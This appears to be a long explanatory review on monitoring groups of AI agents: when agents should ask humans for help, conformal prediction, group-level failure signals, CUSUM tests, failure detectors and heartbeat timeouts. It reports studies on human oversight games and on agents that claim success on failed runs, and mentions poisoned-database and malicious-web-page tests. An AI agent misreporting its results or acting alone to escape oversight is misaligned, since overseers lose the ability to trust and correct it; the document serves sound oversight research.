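The best threshold changes over time because the agent must weigh what another step might reveal against the penalty for taking it. When the penalty is small and another step may settle the question, the agent should wait, which favours a low threshold early on. When the remaining steps carry a large penalty, the agent should hand over anything doubtful early. The simulation described earlier used a small penalty per step, and the threshold stayed below 0.10 until the last of 40 steps. When Shaikh made the penalty ten times larger, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, then fell to about 0.20 near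 step 37. At step 20, finishing the task would add a penalty of 0.40, on a scale where a wrong answer counts as 1. Handing over would add 0.25, made up of 0.15 for the call and 0.10 for the helper's own errors, so even an agent certain of success should hand over. When the helper is a person, their time will usually cost far more than the agent's next step, so a low early threshold seems the better fit for work that the agent can still undo.

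No schedule helps when an agent is confidently wrong. Shaikh altered the simulation so that some failing runs showed the same signs as successful ones. With 30% of failing runs disguised this way, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

Shaikh also ran a small test on real models, with a stronger model as the helper instead of a person. A 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted 257 short programming tasks and could pass them to a 7-billion-parameter model. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. When the small model handed over as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below a fixed threshold of 50%, the pair solved 74.7%. It passed on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Together the models generated slightly less text than the small one did alone, though each word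 from the larger model takes more computing. When the small model finished every task before deciding which to pass on, accuracy was nearly the same as with early handover, but the pair generated 41% more text than the small model alone.

Shaikh, an independent researcher working alone, ran the test once, with one pair of models on one set of tasks. The threshold was fixed, so the test doesn't show whether a changing one works better in practice. Given one run that would succeed and one that would fail, the estimate ranked the successful run higher only 51% of the time at the start of a task, hardly better than chance, and 76% of the time by the end. Handing over to the large model couldn't fix every failure, since it also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed.

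### Asking when several options remain plausible

An agent can also decide when to ask without a trustworthy estimate of its own success. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a shortlist that contains the right answer at least as often as the user specifies. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. For example, a robot might be told to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. Its language model lists possible actions and scores them. If only one makes the shortlist, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

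The cut-off for the shortlist comes from past cases with known answers. Suppose the invented company has 99 such cases and wants the right action on the shortlist at least 90% of the time. It ranks the model's scores for the right action in each case and uses the 90th highest, say 0.2, as the cut-off. If a hundredth case resembles the others, the score of its right action is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of reaching the cut-off. If the possible actions score 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first makes the shortlist and the agent goes ahead with it. If they score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the first two make the shortlist, so the agent asks for help.

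The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, because a poor model produces longer shortlists and asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, Google's PaLM 2 needed help in 67% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 86%, and both met the target. But the guarantee covers all cases together, including those in which a person helped. If a robot asks for help in 67% of cases and fails in 15%, all the failures could be among the 33% in which it acted alone. Almost half of its unaided actions could then be wrong without breaking the guarantee, so engineers should not treat 85% as the reliability of those actions.

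The method also assumes that the person answers correctly and that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the company collects its 99 cases and then upgrades the operating system on its servers, the 90% is no longer guaranteed, and the method does not detect the problem.

Even when the guarantee holds, the robot may ask for help too often to be much use. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, Ren and colleagues' robot completed 74% of trials, against 38% without help, but it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, address this by fine-tuning the model to produce shorter shortlists. Their training penalises a strong rival action only when the right action is already on the shortlist, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to narrow the list. They calibrate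 again after training, which preserves the guarantee, and they report fewer requests for help than with other kinds of fine-tuning. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) instead adjusts the scoring to the surroundings, so a robot can be more cautious in a cluttered scene than in a clear one. Both methods still need representative calibration cases.

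### Confidence across a chain of agents

Suppose that ten agents each carry out one step of a job, with a 97% chance of getting it right. As in the earlier 20-step job, none of them asks for help. If their errors are independent, the job succeeds with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. If the errors tend to occur together, perhaps because the agents run on the same model, the probability may be higher, up to 97%. However the errors are related, it can't be lower than 70%, because the chance that at least one of the ten agents makes an error is at most 10 × 3%, or 30%.

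At a 26% chance of failure and a loss of 100 minutes, the job loses 26 minutes on average, so a five-minute review is worthwhile even though no single step justifies one. If a monitor multiplied the agents' estimates together, the product would fall below 0.95 after two steps. Reviewing after every second step would take 25 minutes in total and save almost nothing. One review just before the job takes effect would take five minutes, if an engineer can check ten steps in that time. This suits jobs such as preparing a new configuration, in which nothing changes on the live servers until the end. If each step alters a live server, a review after the last step would find errors too late to prevent the damage.

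Small errors in confidence also compound across agents. If each of the ten agents reports 97% confidence but is right 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 60% of the time instead of 74%. For the whole job to have a 95% chance of success, each agent would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Ren and colleagues avoid the multiplication by calibrating on complete tasks. For each past task, they take the lowest score that the right action received at any step, and they set the cut-off from those scores. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, even if its steps depend on one another. Their method was for a single robot, but the company could try it with a chain of agents if it had a set of past jobs with the right action marked at every step. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took Ren and colleagues about four hours, though server repairs would probably take longer to label than tabletop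 tasks.

Agents in a group react to one another, a difficulty that a single robot may not face. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study robots that predict how those around them will move. A robot that becomes more cautious because its predictions are uncertain changes how its neighbours behave, so the data used to calibrate the predictions no longer describe those neighbours. Binny and Dixit propose recalibrating repeatedly as the behaviour changes, and they give conditions under which this process stabilises. Something similar could happen at the company if a stricter threshold made some agents pause more often and others took over their work. The company would then need new calibration data from the group, collected under the new threshold.

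### Learning when to check in

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an agent learn when to ask for help instead of giving it a threshold. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human chooses to oversee.

Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some point, the human doesn't lose by it. This rests on two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a "Markov potential game", meaning that when either player alone changes policy, a single shared quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's own expected result. The second is an "ask-burden" condition, which rules out cases where the human benefits simply from being asked more often.

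The easiest way to satisfy both is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. But then the theorem is almost true by definition, since whatever is good for one is good for the other. The hard part is listing every unsafe action in advance and getting the agent to pursue that reward. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step into the future. If γ is 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so even a small difference in rewards could allow a considerable loss.

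In their main experiment, two language models with about 30 billion parameters each played the agent and the human in scenarios with software tools. In one scenario, the agent had to give guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. After training, the agent asked for help at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The figures are impressive, but the researchers had marked which points were risky and attached penalties to them for training. The simulation also made harm impossible once the agent asked and the "human" oversaw its action, whereas a real engineer could approve the wrong guest list. Overman and Bayati leave to future work both tests with real people and the extension to more than two players, which the company would need for its 100 agents and two engineers.

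*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves two guarantees for an idealised agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing its goal risky. First, its average shortfall compared with the best available mentor shrinks towards zero over time. Second, if a kind of event is simple enough to describe, the agent never triggers it when acting for itself before a mentor has. The agent needs a "universal" prior, which no computer can calculate exactly, and the paper leaves workable approximations to later research. The second guarantee also depends on the mentor's behaviour, since it no longer covers an event once a mentor has triggered it.

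The human in the Oversight Game can't override an agent that chooses to act alone. Overman and Bayati imposed this restriction to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. The company doesn't have to adopt it. An agent that is confident and wrong won't ask for help, but a monitor that doesn't rely on the agent's own estimate may still stop it.

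## Which signals show that the whole group is failing?

A group of agents can get nothing done even when a monitor that checks each agent separately finds nothing wrong. Suppose two agents keep undoing each other's configuration changes. Each one issues valid commands and has good reason to be confident, so the problem shows up only in a quantity measured across agents, such as the number of changes still in place an hour later.

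### Signals about one agent and signals about the group

Signals about one agent include a crash, a lost sensor, an abnormal output or a missing heartbeat (a regular message that the agent is still running). Signals about the group combine data from several agents:

- The share of agents lost shows how much capacity remains.
- Connectivity shows whether the agents can still reach one another. A network fault that splits 100 agents into two halves removes none of them, but neither half knows what the other is doing.
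- The task rate is the amount of work completed per hour.
- Disagreement is how often agents give different answers to the same question, such as whether a server is healthy.
- Unexpected communication means messages between agents that have no reason to exchange any, or far more messages than usual.

The task rate is the most direct of these, but the company has to measure it from results rather than from agents' reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined more than 11,000 runs in which agents used software tools to carry out tasks. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 3% in one customer-service setting to nearly half in others. The company should therefore check how many servers are running the new patch instead of counting the agents that report having installed it.

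Some group-wide totals barely change when the group is failing. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) simulated five robots digging a tunnel. When their motors wore out, the robots dug significantly fewer blocks, and every affected robot eventually stopped moving and ran out of power. Yet the swarm's total power use hardly changed, so a threshold on it would not have detected the problem.

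### When one failure is enough

As with the mapping drones, losing one agent justifies calling an engineer only if the others can't make up for it. They can't if the lost agent was the only one that assigned work, or if its fault spreads. Calling an engineer is also justified after a single event that should never happen, such as a message between two agents that the company has isolated from each other.

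The company can detect ordinary losses by counting the agents that are still working. Suppose each agent can carry out at most 125 actions a day (an invented figure, like the others for the company below). The day's 10,000 actions then need 80 agents, so the company can lose 20 without falling behind. The alert has to come earlier to leave time for repairs. If two agents fail every hour and an engineer needs four hours to restore them, eight more will fail in the meantime, so the alert should go off when 88 agents are still working.

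Reliability engineers call a system that needs at least k of its N parts to work a k-out-of-N system. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this model to ten wheeled robots that move as a group towards an infrared beacon. No single robot can sense the beacon's direction. The movement comes from how the robots react to one another, and it takes at least five of them. If robots fail independently, each after eight hours on average, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that at least five still work after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 minutes and 71% after 300.

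Counting works only if a failed robot simply drops out, but in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments some failed robots also held back the rest of the swarm. The robots steer away from neighbours that come too close. A robot that has gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid a neighbour turns towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from the infrared signals that the others emit. A robot that loses all power stops emitting, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive around it. But a robot that has lost only its motors keeps emitting, so the others keep turning back towards it. The table shows how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear, averaged over ten runs of each kind.

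| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot without power | 387 seconds |
| Two robots without power | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds |

In the last case the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and even then it left up to three healthy robots behind with the failed ones. The times varied a lot between runs, so the difference between 328 and 387 seconds could be chance, but the difference between 387 and 879 probably isn't. A monitor that counted missing heartbeats would have detected only the robots that did little harm, not the ones that held back the swarm. At the company, the equivalent would be an agent that still accepts jobs from the others but no longer finishes any work.

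Adding robots can make this worse. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that the time needed to get clear grows in proportion to the size of the swarm, because a larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go. A swarm of ten has a failure every 48 minutes on average and needs about 15 minutes to get clear, while a swarm of 40 has one every 12 minutes and needs almost an hour. In their model, the swarm of 40 has only a 50% chance of continuing to work. This assumes that every failure is motor-only and that the swarm can cope with up to 10% of its robots failing, a tolerance they extrapolated from trials with ten robots. The general trend seems more trustworthy than the number 40.

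A designer can find out which failures hold back the other agents by comparing a group that contains a faulty agent with the same group without that agent. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) applies this comparison to an example swarm of 25 robots that collect and deliver items. By this measure, the swarm tolerated up to three robots that could not communicate, but not even one that could not deliver. Each fault therefore needs its own threshold, because a single threshold for "faulty robots" would be wrong for one of the two.

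### How false alarms multiply

Watching more agents creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose the company's monitor raises a false alarm about any given agent in 0.1% of hours. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 agents is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

in any hour, and 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 91%, in any day. The engineers would receive 2.4 false alarms a day on average from a monitor that is wrong about each agent only once in six weeks.

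Instead of raising the threshold for every agent and accepting more misses, the company could call an engineer only when at least two agents raise an alarm in the same hour. The chance of a false call is then one minus the chance of no alarms and the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.46%

That is about one false call every nine days. Requiring three agents would reduce it to about one every nine months.

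The two-agent rule will usually still detect a fault that affects many agents. If a bad update reaches ten agents and the monitor has a 30% chance of flagging each of them within an hour, at least one alarm is 97% likely and at least two are 85% likely. But a fault in one agent will almost never trigger the rule. The company could restart an agent automatically after a single alarm and call an engineer only when the two-agent rule is met.

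All of this assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the agents work in 50 pairs and both members of a pair rely on the same log, so one corrupted entry sets off both alarms. Each agent still raises a false alarm in 0.1% of hours, but the two-agent rule now makes a false call in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of hours, about ten times as often as before. If all 100 agents rely on one log, the rule makes a false call in only 0.1% of hours, but requiring more agents no longer helps, because a rule that needs 90 agents will fire just as often as one that needs two. In both cases the company would do better to count the separate logs behind the alarms than to count agents.

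### Why agreement is weak evidence of health

Shared errors also cause the monitor to miss failures. Suppose a service is down and the monitor asks three agents whether it is healthy. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly report that it is healthy in one outage out of 1,000. But if every agent consults the same dashboard, and it still shows old data in 5% of outages, they will all be wrong in at least 5% of outages, even if the monitor asks 100 agents.

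Agents can make the same mistakes because they share a language model as well as data, and using different models only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading every agent to a more accurate model may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the agents more likely to share the ones that remain.

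Two other papers offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would arise between any two forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes both wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident wrong answers to difficult science questions, but with only 46 questions the result was not statistically significant.

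Shared instructions can also make errors occur together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's errors on different questions tend to coincide. The errors showed no detectable pattern when the model produced each answer independently, but they did when all the questions in one pass used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The company's 100 agents probably share most of their prompt, so their errors may coincide too.

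Messages between agents weaken the evidence further. In *AgentForesight* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe how one malformed command or faulty deduction is enough to mislead the agents that build on it. To get independent opinions, the monitor should collect them before the agents see one another's answers. It should also avoid using the agents' own model as a judge. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

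### Adding up weak evidence

Some groups fail without ever having a single very bad hour. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), a paper on robot swarms, notes that many faults develop gradually, while earlier work concentrated on sudden ones. A threshold applied to each hour separately can miss gradual faults, because ten slightly bad hours in a row won't trigger it if each one falls short. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small deviations across hours.

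CUSUM keeps a running total, W. In each period, the monitor takes the logarithm, ℓ, of the latest observation's likelihood ratio (here for a fault against no fault) and updates the total:

new W = max(0, old W + ℓ)

The trigger fires when W, the running total of evidence, reaches a threshold h. Evidence of a fault raises W and evidence of health lowers it, but never below zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) explains that without this floor, a long healthy period would build up a large negative total that later evidence of a fault would first have to cancel.

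Suppose about 4 of the company's actions normally fail each hour, and the company wants to know if this doubles to 8. If failures occur independently, ℓ is 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2, rounded) times the number of failures in the hour, minus 4. The invented run below uses a threshold of 7, and a fault begins at the start of hour 4.

| Hour | Failures | Change (ℓ) | Total (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
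| 1 | 3 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 9 | +2.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.2 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 8 | +1.6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 9 | +2.3 | 7.3 |

The trigger fires at the end of hour 8, after five hours of the fault. None of those hours looks alarming by itself, since even a healthy system has 9 or more failures in about one hour in 50.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the standard results for a threshold of h. The average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ periods, and the average delay is roughly h divided by the amount that W gains per period during a fault. For the company, a threshold of 7 means an average of at least 1,097 hours (about 46 days) between false alarms. W gains about 1.5 an hour once failures have doubled, so the delay is around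 five hours. Lowering the threshold to 5 would save little more than an hour but reduce the guaranteed average time between false alarms to six days. CUSUM thresholds can often be fairly high because the delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

A trigger that fires when 12 actions fail in a single hour would also give a false alarm about every 46 days, but it would take nine hours on average to detect the doubling. CUSUM's advantage can be smaller in practice. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, adding up the evidence cut the delay by 3.4 tokens (short pieces of text), to about 12.

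CUSUM also needs an accurate baseline. If the company's agents take on harder work and normal failures rise to about 6 an hour, the total will stop falling between bad hours and will eventually cross the threshold even though nothing is wrong. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates this problem with five simulated agents that learned changing facts from one another. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A monitor that recalculated its baseline from the last 200 steps mostly avoided false alarms, but it had at most 200 steps to detect a lasting change before that change became part of the baseline. The paper shows that CUSUM has the same trade-off. The company could update its baseline only when an engineer confirms that a change is legitimate, which takes some of her time but prevents a slow decline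 from being treated as normal.

A CUSUM rule may also fail when the model changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting drift in long dialogues on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on the first new model and 1 of 18 on the second. A plain threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16, but also fired on 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues.

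### Tests on groups of language-model agents

Published tests on groups of language-model agents report very different error rates, partly because they define failure differently. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, recorded thousands of runs of two systems, a stock-market assistant with 3 agents and a research-writing assistant with 9. They trained detectors on each run's totals, such as steps, tool calls and seconds. Their best detector, which learned from labelled examples, caught 97% of the faulty stock-market runs and 99% of the faulty writing runs. The precision they report implies false alarms on about 0.4% of normal stock-market runs and 12% of normal writing runs. Another detector, which learned only from normal runs, caught 96% of the faulty stock-market runs and 98% of the faulty writing runs, with false alarms on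 about 3% and 24% of normal runs.

Those results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as faulty if any agent or tool was called more than once, so a detector that counts steps and tool calls can partly reconstruct the label. The missed failures were mostly short runs in which the agents took a wrong path without repeating themselves or causing an error.

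*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of failures in several multi-agent applications. Its detector learns what normal runs look like from the agents' text and from measurements such as running time, and it flags runs that it cannot reconstruct well. The table compares this detector with GPT-4o, a language model that judged each agent's input and output.

| Failure | *LumiMAS*: caught | *LumiMAS*: false alarms | Judge: caught | Judge: false alarms |
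|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious user input | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

The detector worked well on the malicious web page, which sent agents into loops and so changed the structure of the run. On the poisoned database, it flagged normal runs more often than poisoned ones. A version that used only the agents' text did better there, catching 71% of poisoned runs with 28% false alarms. The company would therefore have to know which failures to expect before choosing a detector, or run several and accept their combined false alarms.

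Failures made up half of the test runs and half of the data Solomon and colleagues used to choose the detector's threshold. Across all the applications, the detector caught 77% of failures and gave false alarms on 27% of normal runs. If only 1 in 100 of the company's jobs fails, then out of 1,000 jobs it would catch about 8 of the 10 failures and raise about 264 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. A second stage, in which a language model reviewed the flagged runs, removed about 60% of the false alarms on average, but that would still leave more than 100.

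These detectors judge a run from its whole record. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide after each step whether to continue or raise an alarm. It located the decisive error more accurately than much larger models, including GPT-4.1. An earlier version, trained in a single stage, labeled every step safe and so caught no errors.

A failure detector may score well by picking up something as trivial as the length of a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied single agents that stopped before finishing a task without producing an error. Given one failed and one successful run, picking the run with more steps identified the failure 72% of the time. The paper's own detector, which uses the model's internal activity, reached 79%. A language-model judge labeled 99% of runs as failures.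 A company testing a group-level detector should therefore first measure how well counting steps identifies failures.

Detecting a failure is also useful only if it leads to action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The failure was detected in a third of them, but detection never led to the faulty state being removed. Most of the runs contained enough evidence to stop them, which suggests that a monitor reading the same records could have helped. However, the sample contains no successful runs, so it cannot show how often the same evidence would have stopped a run that was going well.

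## How long should the system wait before a missed deadline counts as failure?

Sometimes the only sign of trouble is a missing reply or result. The monitor then needs a timeout, which is how long it waits before treating the absence as a failure. If the timeout is too short, the monitor treats slow agents as failed, but if it is too long, a failed agent holds up the others and an engineer may hear of it too late to help.

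Suppose the invented company's agents have from 22:00 to 06:00 to install a security patch on 600 servers. They work on a few servers at a time so that the service stays up, and they normally finish 100 an hour. The monitor needs three clocks. The first measures the time since an agent's last message, the second measures the time since it last finished patching a server, and the third counts down to 06:00. An agent stuck in a loop can keep replying, so only the second clock will show the problem. Even if every agent replies and makes progress, the group may still be too slow to finish by 06:00.

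### Heartbeats, watchdogs and progress checks

The silence clock usually relies on heartbeats. A watchdog timer does a similar job on the agent's own machine, and works even when the network is down. It counts down to zero and restarts the program if the agent doesn't reset it in time. Both methods can miss a failure if the part of the program that does the work hangs while a background routine keeps sending heartbeats or resetting the timer. The company can make this less likely by having the agent reset the watchdog only after completing a step.

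A progress check measures the work itself. It would have caught the robots in Bjerknes and Winfield's experiments that kept signalling after their motors failed. It would also detect a deadlock, though it would not show which agents were waiting for which.

The timeout for a progress check can be based on how long past jobs took. If 99% of patch installations finish within 25 minutes, a 25-minute timeout will give about six false alarms over 600 servers. If 99.9% finish within 40 minutes, a 40-minute timeout will give fewer than one, but the monitor will detect a stuck job 15 minutes later than with the shorter timeout. Some jobs, such as copying a large database, take hours to finish, so the check has to measure partial progress, such as the amount of data copied.

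### Why silence is never proof

From outside, a crashed agent and a very slow one look the same until the slow one replies. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, study asynchronous networks, which have no limit on how long a message may take, how far clocks may drift or how long a program may spend on one step. In such a network, no timeout is long enough to be certain that a silent agent has crashed. Earlier researchers had proved that no deterministic method can guarantee that a group of programs in such a network will reach a common decision if even one might crash, and this uncertainty is essentially the reason.

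Chandra and Toueg's solution was to let a failure detector make mistakes, but to specify which ones. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every program that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects programs that are still working. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every program, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. The combination they needed is surprisingly weak. Eventually, each crashed program must be permanently suspected by some working program, and at least one working program must no longer be suspected by any working program. The group can then reach a decision as long as a majority of the programs keep working, even if the detector makes mistakes about all the others forever.

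If the detector fails to meet even this standard, Chandra and Toueg's programs may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions. The company should aim for the same property, so that a false suspicion causes only delay. If the monitor reassigns a slow agent's job, two agents may end up changing the same server. Isis, an earlier system that Chandra and Toueg mention, dealt with this by forcing any wrongly suspected program to crash. The company could revoke the silent agent's credentials before giving its job to another.

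They also outline a simple way to set the timeout. Each program regularly sends an "is alive" message. If one arrives after the monitor has started to suspect its sender, the monitor drops the suspicion and lengthens its timeout. In many real networks, this eventually stops the false suspicions about at least one working program. But the timeout never shrinks, so one night of network trouble would leave the company slower to notice dead agents from then on.

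### How many missed heartbeats?

If 100 agents each send a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the monitor should receive 864,000 a day. If 1 in 10,000 arrives late, a monitor that flags an agent after one missed deadline will raise about 86 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than seven hours.

One remedy is to wait for three misses in a row. If delays are independent, the chance that three successive heartbeats are all late is one in a trillion, so the company would see a false suspicion about once in 3,000 years. The monitor would take only 20 seconds longer to detect a dead agent.

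Delays are rarely independent. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, sent a heartbeat about every 100 milliseconds from a computer in Switzerland to one in Japan for a week. Neither machine failed, but the network lost about 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats. If the losses had been independent, three in a row would have occurred about once in three weeks. But the losses came in 814 bursts, 48 of them at least 34 heartbeats long, and the longest burst lasted nearly two minutes.

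The five longest bursts each lasted more than 50 seconds. With heartbeats every 10 seconds, the three-miss rule would have wrongly declared the Swiss machine dead at least five times that week. To avoid a false alarm during the longest burst, a monitor would have to wait for about a dozen misses, and it would then take two minutes to detect a real crash.

The company can do better by checking which other agents are silent. If 40 agents behind the same network switch miss their heartbeats together, a switch failure is more likely than 40 separate crashes, and the engineer needs only one alert about the switch. If all 100 go silent at once, the monitor's own connection may have failed.

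### A suspicion score

Hayashibara and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score, φ (phi), that rises the longer an agent is silent:

φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and P(t) is the probability that a heartbeat from a working agent would take longer than t to arrive. The detector estimates P(t) by fitting a bell curve to the gaps between recent heartbeats (a thousand in most of the tests). A suspicion raised at a φ of 1 would be wrong about 10% of the time, at a φ of 2 1% of the time, and at a φ of 3 0.1% of the time.

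The same length of silence is stronger evidence of failure on a steady network than on an erratic one. Suppose an agent's heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second. After 12 seconds of silence, φ is 4.5. If the standard deviation were 2 seconds, φ would be only 0.8. The detector adapts as conditions change, and unlike Chandra and Toueg's growing timeout, it can become quicker again once the network recovers.

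A score can also trigger different responses at different thresholds. In an example from the paper, a master program hands out jobs to workers. When a worker goes silent, the program stops sending it new jobs at a low threshold, gives its unfinished jobs to others at a moderate one, and removes it from the list of workers at a high one. The company could respond automatically at the first two thresholds and alert an engineer only at the third.

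The threshold has to allow for the number of heartbeats. At a φ of 3, 0.1% of the 864,000 daily heartbeats would lead to false suspicions, or 864 a day. The company would need a φ of 6 to reduce that to about one a day.

Even that is optimistic, because the bell curve describes late heartbeats much better than lost ones. On the steady network above, one lost heartbeat leaves a gap of 20 seconds. The formula gives such a gap a probability near zero, so φ passes any reasonable threshold. In the week-long test, single lost heartbeats also caused false suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12, although a φ of 8 is supposed to mean one mistake in 100 million. Detection time rose sharply once the threshold passed 10 or 11. The company should therefore choose its threshold by counting false suspicions in its own records and treat the formula's probabilities as a rough guide.

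Hayashibara and colleagues tested the φ detector and an existing adaptive detector on the same data, and found the φ detector slightly more accurate at fast settings and slightly less accurate at cautious ones. Its advantage is that several programs can read the same score and apply different thresholds. It is still in use. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes a version for distributed software that sends heartbeats every second by default. The University of Illinois' *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*, a lecture slide on a widely used database, gives a detection time of 10 to 15 seconds in practice for a φ of 5.

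### Working backwards from a deadline

So far the timeouts have depended on how agents and networks usually behave. A deadline imposes its own limit, because an alert is useful only if there is still time to act on it:

latest useful moment = deadline − human response time − time to carry out the correction

Suppose an engineer woken at night usually needs 15 minutes to answer and understand the problem, and at most 40 minutes in 95% of cases. Fixing the fault takes another 30 minutes, after which the agents resume patching 100 servers an hour. If they stop with 300 servers left, the fix and the remaining patching take three and a half hours. The latest useful time to alert the engineer is then 01:50, which allows 40 minutes for the response and still lets the work finish by 06:00. With 100 servers left, the latest time is 03:50.

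The schedule has two hours to spare, and the engineer's response and the fix take 70 minutes, so the monitor has 50 minutes to detect that the agents have stopped. This is true whether they stop at 01:00, when 300 servers remain on a normal night, or at 03:00, when 100 remain. A progress check with a 25-minute timeout fits within that limit, but an hourly report might not. If the company had planned with the usual response time of 15 minutes, it would have allowed 75 minutes for detection, and about half of the calls made at the last moment would have come too late.

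A slowdown is harder to notice than a stoppage. If the agents patch only 70 servers an hour from the start, they will finish about 34 minutes late. The engineer may need 40 minutes to respond, during which the agents continue at that rate, and the fix then stops them for 30 minutes. If they return to 100 an hour afterward, the monitor has to call her by 02:20 for them to finish by 06:00. At that point about 300 servers still need the patch and the deadline is more than three and a half hours away.

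The formula gives the last moment at which a call can help, which isn't necessarily the best moment. An early call may wake someone for a delay that the agents would have recovered from on their own, so the monitor can reasonably keep gathering evidence while there is time to spare. When a person may not be able to respond in time, the system has to act by itself and tell them afterwards. For example, if a disk will be full in 20 minutes and an engineer may need 40 to respond, the system could stop the program that is filling the disk. It also needs a plan for when the engineer doesn't answer.

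### When it helps to leave the group alone

Neglect tolerance is how long a person can leave a robot unattended without its performance getting worse. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) uses a model in which performance depends on the robot's autonomy, the complexity of the situation and how long the operator has been away, which also affects performance after the operator returns. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment with four robot control systems, in which neglect did less harm to the more autonomous ones. For the company, neglect tolerance sets the longest acceptable gap between inspections. If the agents' success rate stays acceptable for six hours without an engineer, someone should check them at least every six hours.

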